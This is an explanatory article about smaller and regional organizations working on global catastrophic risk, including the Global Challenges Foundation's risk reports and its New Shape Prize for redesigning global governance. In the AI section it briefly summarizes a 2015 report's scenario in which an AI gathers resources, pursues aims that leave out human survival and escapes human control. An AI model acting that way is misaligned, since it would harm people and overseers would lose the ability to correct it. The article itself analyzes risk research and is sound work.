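# Smaller and regional organizations working on global catastrophic risk

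## What these organizations are and how they differ from the main centers

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to a large part of humanity across several continents. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a group that works on such risks in Latin America and Spain, gives three examples in *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks*: a major volcanic eruption, a pandemic and a nuclear war. A few institutes, most of them at universities, dominate the study of these risks. Smaller organizations also work in the field, including a Swedish foundation, a research group on emergency food, a Dutch media campaign and a network of futurists.

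Existential risk is a narrower term than global catastrophic risk, and means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The EA Forum's *Existential risk* entry lists asteroids and supervolcanoes as natural examples, and AI with the wrong aims and accidents in synthetic biology as human-made ones. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors died out or never recovered.

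Scholars dispute the second half of the definition, about lost prospects. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant school in the field measures existential risk by the amount of future value at stake, and defines that value using ethical assumptions most people do not share. They also call this approach undemocratic. Kemp himself works at one of the field's main centers. Their criticism matters less for most of the smaller organizations, whose work would make sense even to someone who cared only about people alive today.

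One assumption Cremer and Kemp have in mind is longtermism, the view that effects on people far in the future are a main moral reason for acting now. This view can change how a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction compares with a war that is certain to kill 20 million people. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today count, the extinction risk amounts to eight million expected deaths, and the war is worse. But if another 100 billion people would be born if humanity survived, a longtermist would also count the expected loss of 100 million future lives and put extinction first.

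Effective altruism is a movement whose members compare causes by how much good a given amount of money or work does. A member with $1,000 to give might compare malaria nets with AI safety research and pick whichever would do more good. Denkenberger (2025), a co-founder of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), used this reasoning to ask the movement for donations. He granted that AI safety should get more money in total than preparation for food catastrophes, but argued that the next dollar would do comparable good in either.

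A common working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A chess program falls far short of this, while a single system that could draft a contract, debug software and plan a laboratory experiment as well as professionals would be close. Authors differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI, so a forecast of when it will arrive means little unless the forecaster states the threshold.

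### The main centers and the smaller bodies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the institute claims to have helped start the discussion of existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism. Oxford also housed the Global Priorities Institute, and Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The best-funded American organizations include the Future of Life Institute and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which began with $55 million from a single grant-maker.

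Both Oxford institutes have since closed. The Future of Humanity Institute shut on 16 April 2024. By its own account, the Oxford faculty that housed it had frozen its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. A university gives a research group standing and a supply of students, but it can also close the group. The smaller organizations mostly lack these advantages and avoid this risk, but they face other risks, chiefly the loss of a main donor.

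The Existential Risk Observatory began as a typical small organization. Otto Barten, a physicist and energy engineer, founded it in Amsterdam in May 2021. In its launch post, it described itself as self-funded and introduced a team of seven, including a treasurer, a secretary, a conference organizer and a marketer. Its only method was informing the public debate, and it had no university behind it. By contrast, the members of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) include an assistant professor, several research associates and managers for academic programs, according to a page from the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP).

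The other bodies share some of these traits. The Global Challenges Foundation had plenty of money, but it came from one man. László Szombatfalvy, a Swedish financial analyst, gave 500 million Swedish kronor to create it, according to the foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. ALLFED has more people than most. An undated press article, Voice Media Group's *This Organization Is Working on a Post-Apocalypse Food Plan*, puts its team at 26, all working remotely. It specializes in a single question, how to feed everyone when farming fails. ALLFED concentrates on events that could take away 5% or more of the world's calories, and a catastrophe can cross that threshold while still being far from existential.

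ORCG limits its work by region. It reasons that most organizations in the field are in the English-speaking world and, to a lesser extent, in central and northern Europe, so a newcomer elsewhere is more likely to find useful work that nobody has taken up. Its staff also argue that generic advice can backfire, because a proposal has to fit a country's institutions and reach officials in terms they recognize, and officials listen to people they have come to trust. The case is plausible, though ORCG stands to gain from it. Other groups with a national focus work in Israel, Australia and New Zealand.

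Two organizations fit the pattern less well. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) began at Harvard Law School, where its founders met and launched the Legal Priorities Project in 2019. Its director teaches at Cambridge. The Millennium Project began under the American Council for the United Nations University. Its central office is small, but according to its *Current Activities* page, it has 72 "nodes" worldwide, each a self-organizing group of people and institutions that helps with the project's studies or runs its own.

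The table gives the basic facts, nearly all from the organizations' own accounts.

| Organization | Country | Founded | Founder | Main method | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges Foundation | Sweden | 2012 | László Szombatfalvy | Risk reports, a prize competition, meetings on global governance | Climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military AI, asteroids |
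| ALLFED | United States (address in Colorado, remote staff) | 2017 | David Denkenberger and Ray Taylor | Research on emergency foods, advice to governments | Anything that could collapse the food supply, such as nuclear winter, eruptions or extreme pandemics |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Netherlands | 2021 | Otto Barten | Media articles, events, policy advice | Existential risks in general at first, now mainly AI |
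| The Millennium Project | United States, with nodes worldwide | 1996 | Jerome Glenn (co-founder) | Expert surveys and reports on the future | Global challenges of many kinds, with AGI now prominent |
| LawAI | United States and United Kingdom | 2019, as the Legal Priorities Project | Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez | Legal research, advice, fellowships | AI only; earlier also pandemics and the design of institutions |
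| ORCG | Spain and Latin America | 2023 | A founding team | Policy reports, workshops, advice to officials | Loss of sunlight, biological risks, AI |

Some entries involve a choice about which founding date to use or whom to name as founder. According to its own chronology, the Millennium Project began with a preliminary study in 1991, was formally established in 1996 and became an independent non-profit in 2009. Sevilla and colleagues (2023) announced ORCG's newly hired team in *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* but did not single out a founder. The Global Challenges Foundation's list of risks comes from its *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*.

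The smaller bodies and the centers also share people. Several of Stuart Armstrong's papers are on the Future of Humanity Institute's list of its key work. He also wrote the central chapter of *12 Risks with infinite impact*, his and Pamlin's early report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, helped with the report's methods. Cullen O'Keefe, LawAI's director of research, is on the Future of Humanity Institute's list for a 2020 paper about sharing the profits of AI.

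### Four routes to influence

An organization with a handful of staff cannot outspend a large institute or a government department, but it can still matter if it does research that nobody else does, drafts text that officials adopt, shifts public opinion, or trains people who go on to work elsewhere.

ALLFED's case rests mostly on research. Denkenberger describes it as the only organization in the world that works exclusively on preventing a global collapse of the food system. If that is right, each study adds something that would otherwise be missing. One study, which ORCG counts among its own products for 2024, examined how Argentina would feed itself during a nuclear winter. According to ORCG (2024), it found that timely changes to the food system could turn a national famine into a surplus large enough to export to neighboring countries. A general institute at Oxford seems unlikely to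 choose that question. But others may have avoided a topic because they judged it unpromising, so the lack of rivals proves little. The value of the research also depends on whether anyone uses the findings.

Supplying text is a more direct way to influence policy. Officials who must produce a plan or a regulation often lack time and specialist knowledge, so a usable draft saves them work. LawAI describes its job partly as turning "vague wish lists into concrete text". ORCG reports two successes of this kind: a chapter on extreme food catastrophes for Argentine disaster planners, and several proposals that lawmakers included in the European Union's AI Act. Such influence is hard to confirm, because it is usually not public who wrote a particular sentence in a law. Several groups may also have asked for the same wording, and the officials may have been about to write it anyway.

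The Existential Risk Observatory focuses on raising public awareness. Its founders argued that researchers understandably put research first, which leaves few people to explain the risks to everybody else. They expected wider awareness to bring the field more talent, more money, more institutes, higher political priority and greater robustness. Barten later applied the argument to AI law. By the Observatory's own measurements, about 15% of the US public was aware of existential risk from AI, and he saw this low awareness as a major reason why ambitious regulation fails to pass. For this approach to change the law, articles must reach readers and change their minds lastingly, and politicians must then respond.

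Training works more slowly, and the large centers do it too. The Global Priorities Institute placed graduates of its economics program at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and other universities. LawAI runs research fellowships for students and established lawyers, and reports that former participants have taken senior roles in the US government, the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI security institute and AI companies. Of the four routes, training depends least on the organization's survival, since its people can continue the work after it closes, as the Future of Humanity Institute's former staff have done. But the success of alumni may not be due to the training, since a fellowship that selects very able people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing.

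### Outputs and outcomes

Most of the smaller organizations report mainly their outputs, which are things they produce or do, such as reports, meetings and newspaper articles. They report fewer outcomes, which are changes in what other people do, such as a ministry adopting a plan or a parliament changing a law. ALLFED (2024) reported fifteen scientific papers and more than 90 media articles in its review of the year. The Global Challenges Foundation cites over 2,700 entries from 122 countries for the prize it launched in 2016. The Millennium Project reports 65 studies, along with honors such as a place in the University of Pennsylvania's ranking of think tanks, which are evidence of reputation rather than outputs or outcomes.

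There are good reasons for this. A group controls its outputs and can count them each year, whereas a law may take years to pass and have many contributors. The effects of work on rare disasters are also harder to measure. No existential catastrophe has ever occurred, as the introductory website *Existential Risk* notes, so nobody can compare the number of catastrophes before and after a campaign. A group that prepares for nuclear winter cannot show that it has saved lives unless a nuclear winter happens. The best evidence anyone can reasonably ask of it is changes in plans, laws and budgets.

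In 2021, the Existential Risk Observatory's stated aim was to raise awareness of existential risk. It chose to measure this by the number of relevant articles in major news outlets, with a target of at least 25% more in the Netherlands by the end of March 2022. Its targets for 2022 included three articles in leading Dutch media and three in American ones (Existential Risk Observatory, 2022). Articles are easy to count, but the count measures what was published, and a survey of readers would measure awareness more directly.

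ORCG has drawn the distinction more carefully than the others. Its plan for influencing governments has five steps: get the subject onto an institution's agenda, make sure the people there understand it, see it written into policy, see the policy carried out, and spread it to other countries. ORCG has made partial progress on these steps in Argentina, where the chapter went into the working manual of a commission that took part in preparing the national disaster-reduction plan for 2024–2030. This is more than publishing a report, because someone in government had to accept the chapter. It is less than a finished plan that tells a ministry what to do, and less still than a ministry carrying out that plan.

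Claims of outcomes from the large centers need the same scrutiny. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* page credits its center with leading governments and AI companies worldwide to introduce measures against existential risk. None of the smaller bodies claims as much, and this claim too comes from the institution that benefits from it. Other wording doesn't make clear whether there was an outcome. Denkenberger wrote that in 2024 ALLFED "supported governments", naming the UK, Argentina and Sweden's presidency of the Nordic Council. That could mean a briefing that had no effect, or advice that changed what a country keeps in its emergency stores.

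## The Global Challenges Foundation's risk reports and opinion surveys

László Szombatfalvy, who gave the Global Challenges Foundation its starting capital in 2012, came to Sweden as a refugee from Hungary in 1956. In Hungary he had switched from law to art, then the least politically sensitive subject, and become a professional illusionist. He went to business school in Sweden and did so well in the stock market that investing became his full-time work. According to the foundation, his 2009 book, *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*, was about the gravest threats to humanity and ways to overcome them.

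He explained his reasoning in the preface to *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), a report that Pamlin and Armstrong wrote for the foundation. He defined risk as the damage a disaster would do multiplied by its probability, so an extreme disaster can be a large risk even though it is unlikely. He thought politicians had never asked what probability of a global catastrophe is acceptable, because scientists and journalists concentrate on the most likely outcomes. As a result, people live with chances of catastrophe that they would refuse in everyday life.

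Szombatfalvy's second point was that most of these dangers need decisions that cover the whole world, and no global body has the power to make them. NDTV quoted him as saying that today's risks have "outrun the international system's ability to deal with them", in a report on the prize he was offering for a better system. Even if he was right about the problem, a new global body might not help. Governments may fail to reduce nuclear arsenals because they distrust each other, and the new body would contain the same governments.

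### How the 2015 report chose and measured its risks

Pamlin and Armstrong looked for risks with what they called an infinite impact, meaning that all human life ends, or that civilization collapses into great suffering and never recovers. This is close to the usual meaning of existential risk. They searched the academic literature, kept the risks that at least one source suggested could have an infinite impact, and compared the result with the priorities of leading organizations. They left out tsunamis because the damage is too limited, and nearby gamma-ray bursts because nobody could do anything about them. Population growth has no large direct impact, so they treated it as a factor in climate change and ecological collapse.

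They then held two workshops in January 2014, one with risk experts at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and one with people from the financial sector in London. The participants added one risk, a collapse of the global economic and social system, and removed none. This procedure is open enough for critics to check, but it tends to reproduce what the field already believes. Seven of the experts thanked in the report worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, as did Armstrong.

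The report gives two probabilities for most of the twelve risks, both covering the next 100 years. The lower one is the chance of an infinite impact. The higher one is the chance of crossing the "infinite threshold", meaning a disaster severe enough to start a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact. The table shows seven of the risks, and its last column divides the lower probability by the higher one.

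| Risk | Crossing the threshold | Infinite impact | Share of threshold disasters that become infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1.3% |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1.5% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 1.3% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | all |
| Bad global governance in future | not available | not available | – |

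In the last column, the report assumed that humanity would recover from nearly all the other disasters in the table, even very severe ones, but not from AI, because a system capable of crossing the threshold could probably also prevent recovery. The range for AI is too wide to help much in setting priorities. At 10%, AI would be a thousand times more likely than synthetic biology to end civilization permanently, and at zero it would pose no such risk. The report acknowledged that less was known about AI than about any other risk, and that the only estimates came from a small group, many of them AI enthusiasts.

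Szombatfalvy's formula also can't rank the twelve risks if their damage is "infinite", because any probability above zero multiplied by infinite damage gives an infinite risk. To decide which deserves money first, a reader has to compare the probabilities alone or put a finite number on the damage.

Pamlin and Armstrong called their numbers placeholders, which they planned to improve with expert polls, simulations and fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back through its possible causes). They also graded each risk on how well scientists understand the chain of events, how much data exists, and whether the available estimates are calculations or guesses. By these grades, the asteroid figure was much better supported than the one for AI.

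### From a yearbook to a report every two years

Szombatfalvy called the 2015 report a yearbook in his preface, but the foundation soon stopped publishing every year. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) lists earlier editions for 2016, 2017, 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024, and describes the report as now biennial. The slower pace matters most for risks that change quickly. The newest edition warned that the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals would expire in February 2026, about two months after publication, unless the two countries extended it. On the current schedule, the next edition will come out around the end of 2027.

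The foundation's definition of global catastrophic risk has also changed. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, on which it again worked with a group in Oxford, covered events that might kill a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today. The foundation has since replaced the tenth with "a large part of humanity", which makes it harder to decide which risks to include.

The current edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* by Denton, Rockström and colleagues, came out on 15 December 2025, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. It covers five risks. Orback, a strategic adviser to the foundation, writes in the foreword, *Forward*, that each part begins with a two-page overview of the risk and its governance, followed by an expert's article on one theme. He calls the five risks today's most threatening, but neither he nor his colleagues explain how they chose them. Five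 of the twelve risks from 2015 remain in some form. Pandemics and supervolcanoes no longer have chapters, although one contributor uses COVID-19 as an example of a global catastrophe.

The foundation invites senior people in their fields to write for it, and many of them have a stake in what they recommend. Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström, who wrote the opening chapter, co-chair the Earth Commission and recommend building its safety limits into international law. The foundation names the commission as a partner, and Rockström sat on the foundation's board in 2015. Romana Kofler, who wrote about asteroids, works for the UN office whose response she describes. Such people know their subjects from direct experience, but they are unlikely to conclude that their own institution is unsuited to the task.

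### What the 2026 chapters claim

Denton and Rockström open with the stability of the Earth system. Scientists have proposed nine planetary boundaries, limits on pressures such as climate change, freshwater use and the loss of biodiversity. Humanity has now crossed seven, most recently the one for ocean acidification. Denton and Rockström expect a temporary overshoot, followed by a return to safe levels from mid-century onward. They argue that this return would require countries to halve global emissions every decade until 2050 while restoring damaged ecosystems.

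The climate chapter begins by noting that 2024 was 1.55°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. Manjana Milkoreit, a researcher at the University of Oslo, argues that governments still plan for gradual and reversible change. But the Earth system has more than 20 "tipping elements", such as ice sheets and ocean currents, which can shift into a new state once warming passes a threshold, and often cannot shift back. As evidence that a threshold can be close, she cites warm-water coral reefs, which have reached theirs. She wants institutions that act on early warnings and represent future generations. According to the foundation's overview in the same chapter, the reefs may stop functioning within a decade, while Milkoreit expects them to die back over two. Both cite the same 2025 report on tipping points.

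The overview's chapter on ecological collapse uses the Aral Sea as a warning. It was once the world's fourth-largest lake, but irrigation projects shrank it by 90%. Countries have agreed on hundreds of environmental and development targets and met only about a tenth of them. David Obura, a coral reef scientist who chairs the UN-backed scientific panel on biodiversity, blames a system of global governance that the victors of the Second World War designed for themselves. According to an Earth Commission notice, he argues that preventing biodiversity loss requires fairer power relations and solutions that work from the local level upward. There is strong evidence of local damage, but it is harder to establish that many local collapses would lead to a worldwide one that threatens human survival, and Obura doesn't estimate how likely that is.

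The chapter on weapons of mass destruction covers chemical and biological weapons briefly and nuclear weapons at length. The world has an estimated 12,241 nuclear weapons, and Russia and the United States hold more than 90% of them. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argues that the main danger now comes from fighting that crosses between land, cyberspace and outer space, because a conventional attack can look like the start of a nuclear one. In June 2025 a Ukrainian drone attack damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear force. If Moscow had interpreted the attack as a Western attempt to disarm it, he writes, the response could have been far worse. He proposes that rivals agree on which acts count as escalation, use hotlines, and give advance notice of risky operations.

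Kofler's chapter on near-Earth asteroids is the most optimistic. Astronomers have found more than 96% of the asteroids over one kilometer across, which are large enough to disrupt the global climate. Smaller ones are much harder to find. On 29 January 2025, a network of observatories told the UN that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 had a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. This exceeded the 1% threshold for a formal warning, so the UN's space office notified every member state for the first time. The probability peaked at 3.1%, and by 24 February more observations had reduced it to 0.004%.

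The episode shows that an international warning system can work, which supports Szombatfalvy's case for global institutions. But it is a favorable example, because no country gains from an asteroid strike and sharing telescope data requires little sacrifice. Countries' interests conflict much more over cutting emissions or nuclear arsenals. The asteroid, about 60 meters wide, was also too small to cause what the foundation defines as a global catastrophe. According to the overview, objects of that size could destroy a city.

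### Artificial intelligence in 2015 and in 2026

The 2026 edition covers AI only as an aid to military decisions, although the foundation's website labels the chapter "Artificial Intelligence". Denise Garcia, a professor of political science at Northeastern University, writes about decision-support systems, which analyze intelligence data and recommend actions to commanders. Several countries already use them. Their appeal is speed, since a commander who understands the battlefield sooner can act before an opponent does.

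Garcia and the foundation's overview describe several ways in which this could go wrong:

- A system that has learned from past data can give unpredictable answers in a situation unlike any it has seen, and an enemy can feed it false information on purpose.
- Its reasoning is often opaque, so an officer can't check a recommendation in the time available and may simply accept it.
- If the other side has similar systems, both have less time to think, and leaders may authorize an attack before they understand what is happening.
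- Nobody may be clearly responsible for an unlawful strike that a machine suggested and a person approved.

Garcia considers AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons the gravest danger. A faulty early-warning system could report an attack that isn't happening. A country might also lose confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike and be tempted to launch them early. Wan is less convinced that this deserves so much attention. In his chapter he calls it important, but finds the wider mixing of nuclear and conventional forces arguably more worrying.

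These warnings rest mostly on reasoning about what could happen. Garcia names no case in which a decision-support system escalated a conflict, and she gives no probabilities. She is more concrete about diplomacy. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons work by consensus, which makes breakthroughs hard. A group of smaller and middle-sized states held summits on responsible military AI in 2023 and 2024. In the UN General Assembly, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and 165 voted for one on military AI in November 2024, with two against. None of these efforts has produced binding rules. She recommends that states share more information about their military systems, build safeguards into them from the start, and settle who is legally accountable.

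The table compares this chapter with Armstrong's treatment of AI in 2015.

| | 2015 report | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Future machines of extreme intelligence | Decision-support systems that armed forces already use |
| How it does harm | It gathers resources and pursues aims that leave out human survival | Commanders rely on fast and unreliable advice in a crisis |
| Worst outcome discussed | Human extinction | Unintended escalation, possibly to nuclear war |
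| Probability | 0–10% in 100 years | None |
| Proposed response | Make sure such systems have aims compatible with ours, and watch how capable they become | Transparency, legal accountability, technical safeguards, international cooperation |
| Military use | Mentioned in passing | The whole subject |

The 2026 edition leaves out the danger at the center of the 2015 account, an AI that people can't control because it has aims of its own. The overview warns of a different loss of control, in which wars might run at the speed of algorithms and people could only watch an escalation they started and can no longer stop. This would happen because human leaders had handed decisions to systems that work faster than they can think, not because the machines had aims of their own. Garcia also leaves out systems more capable than people and the competition between companies to build them.

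This choice is defensible. Military AI already exists, diplomats are negotiating about it, and a foundation devoted to global governance can contribute something there. Loss of control over more advanced systems is more speculative, and fewer international talks deal with it. But someone who reads the report to learn about the biggest risks facing humanity would not find out that the foundation once published an estimate of up to a 10% chance that AI would end civilization. The foundation could have added a paragraph explaining why it had narrowed the subject.

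The chapter's narrower subject also leaves out a disagreement about openness. In 2015 Armstrong summarized a mathematical model of an AI race in which teams can skip safety precautions to finish first. The outcome was safer when the teams didn't know how far the others had got. Garcia argues the opposite for armies, since secrecy leads each side to assume the worst about its rivals and race harder. Both could be right, because the model concerns a race to build one decisive technology, while Garcia is writing about rival forces that already have the systems. A chapter on both kinds of AI would have needed to cover when openness helps and when it speeds up a race.

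### What the opinion surveys can show

Szombatfalvy blamed inaction partly on the public not knowing the odds, so the foundation had good reason to find out what people think. Besides its reports, it has commissioned opinion surveys in several countries. These surveys can show whether opinion differs between countries and, if the wording stays the same, whether it changes over the years.

The polling is much weaker as evidence that people want a particular reform. If a pollster asks whether the world needs a stronger organization to deal with global risks, many respondents will say yes because they agree with almost any sensible-sounding statement, and this one has no stated cost. Some of the same people would probably say no if asked whether the organization should be able to overrule their own parliament on energy or defense. A large majority for the first question therefore shows goodwill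 toward cooperation, not support for a world body with binding powers. The Global Challenges Foundation also lists advocacy for better governance of global risks among its aims, which is another reason to check the exact wording of the questions before relying on the percentages.

An online poll misses people without internet access, which distorts the results most in poorer countries. Answers about which risk is most serious mainly reflect what respondents have heard about, so they can't replace the probability estimates that the later reports lack.

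### Reach, and the case against essays

The 2015 report got international press coverage. Common Dreams (2015), an American news site, presented it as a study by Oxford researchers of events that could end the world, and reported its ten proposals for reducing the danger. The report grouped its twelve risks by type and did not rank them, but IBTimes UK wrote that climate change and nuclear war, which happened to come first, topped the list.

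The 2026 edition has had a similar reception. Future Earth publicized it, as did DKKV, a German organization for disaster preparedness. An opinion column from March 2026, QOSHE's *The greatest danger is not war*, called the destabilization of the Earth system the greatest threat to humanity and attributed this warning to the foundation. The report doesn't rank the risks either, but it covers the Earth system first and gives two of its five risk chapters to the environment, which may be where the columnist got the idea.

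Because the 2026 edition has no numbers, a finance ministry with a fixed budget can't tell from it whether asteroids deserve more attention than nuclear weapons. Each of the five risks gets seven to nine pages, which suggests they are about equally important, and hardly anyone in the field believes that.

The lack of numbers also weakens the foundation's argument. In the concluding chapter, three of its staff write that the world mobilizes when an asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting Earth, but has no comparable response to the risk that the Atlantic currents that influence weather across much of the globe will collapse. They call the second risk "far higher" but don't estimate it. They also call the consequences equally catastrophic for the world, although the 1% threshold applies to asteroids as small as ten meters across. They may well be right that the risk is neglected, but their argument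 depends on a comparison of probabilities and damage that the report doesn't include.

The essay format has advantages, though. Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026), reviewing the edition for the Global Governance Forum, praise it for making complex subjects accessible and for explaining what is at stake in each risk and where governance falls short. The Forum is a partner of the foundation, so the praise isn't independent, but the description is accurate. A diplomat preparing for talks on military AI learns more from Garcia's account of the three negotiating tracks than from a figure of 0–10%. Numbers can also mislead. People might have quoted the 2015 placeholders as measurements. A single probability for climate change, which is already under way, means little until someone defines the outcome.

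The foundation could combine the two formats by adding the 2015 grades for understanding, data and type of estimate to the two-page overviews, next to a rough range where one exists. Readers could then see which risks experts can estimate and which they can only describe.

Pamlin and Armstrong wrote that their report's success should be measured only by how it contributed to concrete results, and that it would have achieved its goals when key decision-makers recognized the scale of the risks. Press coverage doesn't meet that test. Lopez-Claros and Miller don't name any government that used the 2026 edition, though they would have every reason to mention one.

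## The New Shape Prize and the attempt to redesign global governance

The Global Challenges Foundation also sought a remedy for what its founder saw as the common cause of these risks, the lack of any global body able to deal with them. On 24 November 2016, it opened the New Shape Prize, a competition with $5 million in prize money (*Re-Shape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges*, 2016).

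The Global Challenges Foundation (2016) set out the brief in a second release five days later. Entrants had to design decision-making structures through which countries could tackle problems such as climate change and nuclear war, rather than solutions to the problems themselves. The focus was on climate change, major environmental damage, violent conflict and extreme poverty. Anyone in the world could enter, alone or in a group. Entries could run to 9,250 words in any of six languages, and the best would earn at least $1 million, according to WNYC's *Win $1 Million For Your Bright Idea To Fix The World* (2017).

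One of the winners was Natalie Samarasinghe, then head of the United Nations Association in the UK. Her entry, *A Truly Global Partnership* (Samarasinghe, 2018), answered the judging criteria one by one. By her account, a good model had to serve all of humankind, reach decisions without crippling delays, handle the risks effectively, have enough money and staff, earn trust, adapt to new circumstances, prevent abuses of power and hold decision-makers to account. It also had to be acceptable to governments and workable in the foreseeable future. These demands conflict. For example, a body that can overrule governments may handle risks better, but governments are less likely to accept it.

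### From 2,702 entries to three winners

The foundation planned to close the competition on 24 May 2017 and announce the winners that November, but it accepted entries until September 2017 and gave the awards on 29 May 2018, at a forum in Stockholm. The fullest account is by another winner, Arthur Dahl, a retired senior official of the UN's environment program. His *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* (Dahl 2018) gives a total of 2,702 entries from 122 countries. Regional panels reviewed all the entries, a global panel chose the semi-finalists, and 14 finalists went to the jury.

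Dahl puts the number of semi-finalists at about a hundred, while Democracy Without Borders, which sent a representative to the forum, puts it at around 60. The smaller number looks right, because the *New Shape Prize Library*, the foundation's online library, was meant to hold all the semi-final entries and lists just over 60 different titles. One semi-final entry proposed a World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks but did not reach the final. The 14 finalists included a Romanian science fiction author with a plan for a league of cities, and a Princeton student who proposed governance through clubs.

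Maria Ivanova, a professor of global governance at the University of Massachusetts Boston, chaired the jury. *Professor Maria Ivanova Served as Chair of Jury*, a post on her university's blog, says the jury had nine members, but Dahl names only eight, including a former president of Kiribati and a Swedish professor of philosophy. Each finalist defended a proposal before the jury in private, then presented it again at the forum, which drew more than 200 people.

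The jury chose three proposals, and the foundation gave each of them $600,000, a total of $1.8 million. The foundation confirms the sum for Samarasinghe in *Five ways UN can help solve the global trust crisis* (2023). The winners were a team of three and two individuals, and the news site Countercurrents wrongly reported that these five people had divided the whole $5 million. Dahl says his team came first, but it received the same amount as the others. No entry received the $1 million that WNYC had reported.

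That left $3.2 million unawarded. Dahl writes that the foundation "decided" on the lower total but doesn't say why or where the rest went. Some of it may have gone to the working groups that the foundation planned to support to develop the best ideas. A sponsor can reasonably hold back part of a prize if the entries disappoint. But every announcement gave the figure of $5 million, which presumably attracted many of the entrants, so they deserved an explanation.

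### The winning proposals

Dahl's partners were Augusto Lopez-Claros, an economist with the World Bank and Georgetown University, and Maja Groff, an international lawyer in The Hague. They wanted to rewrite the UN Charter, and Countercurrents' *A World Federation New Ideas* (2018) reprints their text. Under their plan, the General Assembly could pass binding laws on peace, security and the global environment. Each country now has one vote there, regardless of population. The new Assembly would have 758 representatives, with 40 each for the three most populous countries and one each for the 40 smallest. National parliaments would choose the representatives at first. Voters would elect half of them after eight years and all of them after sixteen.

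An Executive Council of 24 members would replace the Security Council, and no country would have a veto. A major decision would need 16 votes, including a majority of the eight most populous members and a majority of the other 16. Large countries would still have some protection, because on particularly sensitive matters the Assembly might need the support of two-thirds of the representatives from the 19 most populous countries. China, India and the United States would hold 120 of those countries' 330 seats, enough to block a decision if they voted together.

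Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff also planned for enforcement. Every UN member would have to accept the rulings of the International Court of Justice. At the time, only 71 states had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction. Economic sanctions and, as a last resort, a UN force of 500,000 to a million volunteers would back the court. A fixed share of national sales taxes would pay for the new system. They calculated that 0.1% of the world's economic output would come to about $75 billion a year, and that a force of 800,000 would cost about $70 billion.

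All this requires amending the Charter, which the five permanent members of the Security Council would have to approve. They have strong reasons to refuse. Under the team's population thresholds, Britain and France would each get five of the 758 seats and Russia ten, and all three would lose their permanent places on the council. The team expected resistance and suggested first removing the rule that requires the five to consent to amendments, but this would itself take an amendment, which the five could block. The remaining options were to change the rule informally through practice, or for a majority of states to found a new organization without the holdouts, as they did with the International Criminal Court.

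Samarasinghe considered Security Council reform a distraction, since the five permanent members were in no rush to give up their privileges and governments couldn't agree on what a new council should look like. She proposed changing the UN's agencies instead, using as her model the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers have voted alongside governments since 1919. In an agency with 193 member states, 64 businesses, 64 non-profit groups and 64 youth organizations would join the states as members. The states would elect them by a two-thirds vote for a five-year term, renewable once. The board of the World Food Programme, for instance, would grow from 36 members to 72.

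She also wanted the agencies to hand over most of their development work, which took up about 75% of UN funding, to companies and charities that would bid for contracts. The UN could then concentrate on tasks that nobody else can do, such as settling conflicts. None of this needs a Charter amendment, although members of many agencies would have to change those agencies' founding treaties.

Samarasinghe's funding estimates are about 100 times too high. She calculated that ten companies with revenues of $5 billion each could raise $500 million by paying 0.01% of revenue, but they would raise $5 million. She also estimated that a 0.01% fee on large companies in the UN's business network would bring in $64.5 billion, more than the whole UN system costs in a year, but her inputs give about $650 million. She offered the $64.5 billion figure only as an illustration, but also cited it as proof that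 there was no shortage of money.

The third winner, the entrepreneur Soushiant Zanganehpour, wanted to bypass national governments. *AI-Supported Global Governance through Bottom-Up Deliberation* (Zanganehpour 2018) proposed giving everyone a digital identity on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly alter. People would use this identity to propose, debate and vote on policies. AI would improve the drafts, simulate their effects on budgets and find where opposing groups agree. The most popular ideas would go to "citizen parliaments" for cities, countries and the world. A global parliament of mayors would also pass measures, mostly with the approval of their cities' residents.

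Zanganehpour would test the system in special zones with their own legal rules, then spread it until it complemented or replaced existing institutions. The plan would need no Charter amendment at the start, but a government would have to permit each zone. He also had a commercial interest in the idea, because he modeled one of the tools on Swae, a platform he had founded and led as chief executive.

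| | Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff | Samarasinghe | Zanganehpour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main change | A UN that can make binding law | Outside groups get half the votes in UN agencies | Online assemblies and a parliament of mayors |
| Who votes | Representatives, weighted by population | States, businesses, non-profits and youth groups | Individuals with a verified identity |
| Enforcement | Courts, sanctions, then a UN force | Public assessments, loss of contracts or seats for outside groups | Binding rulings for those who opt in |
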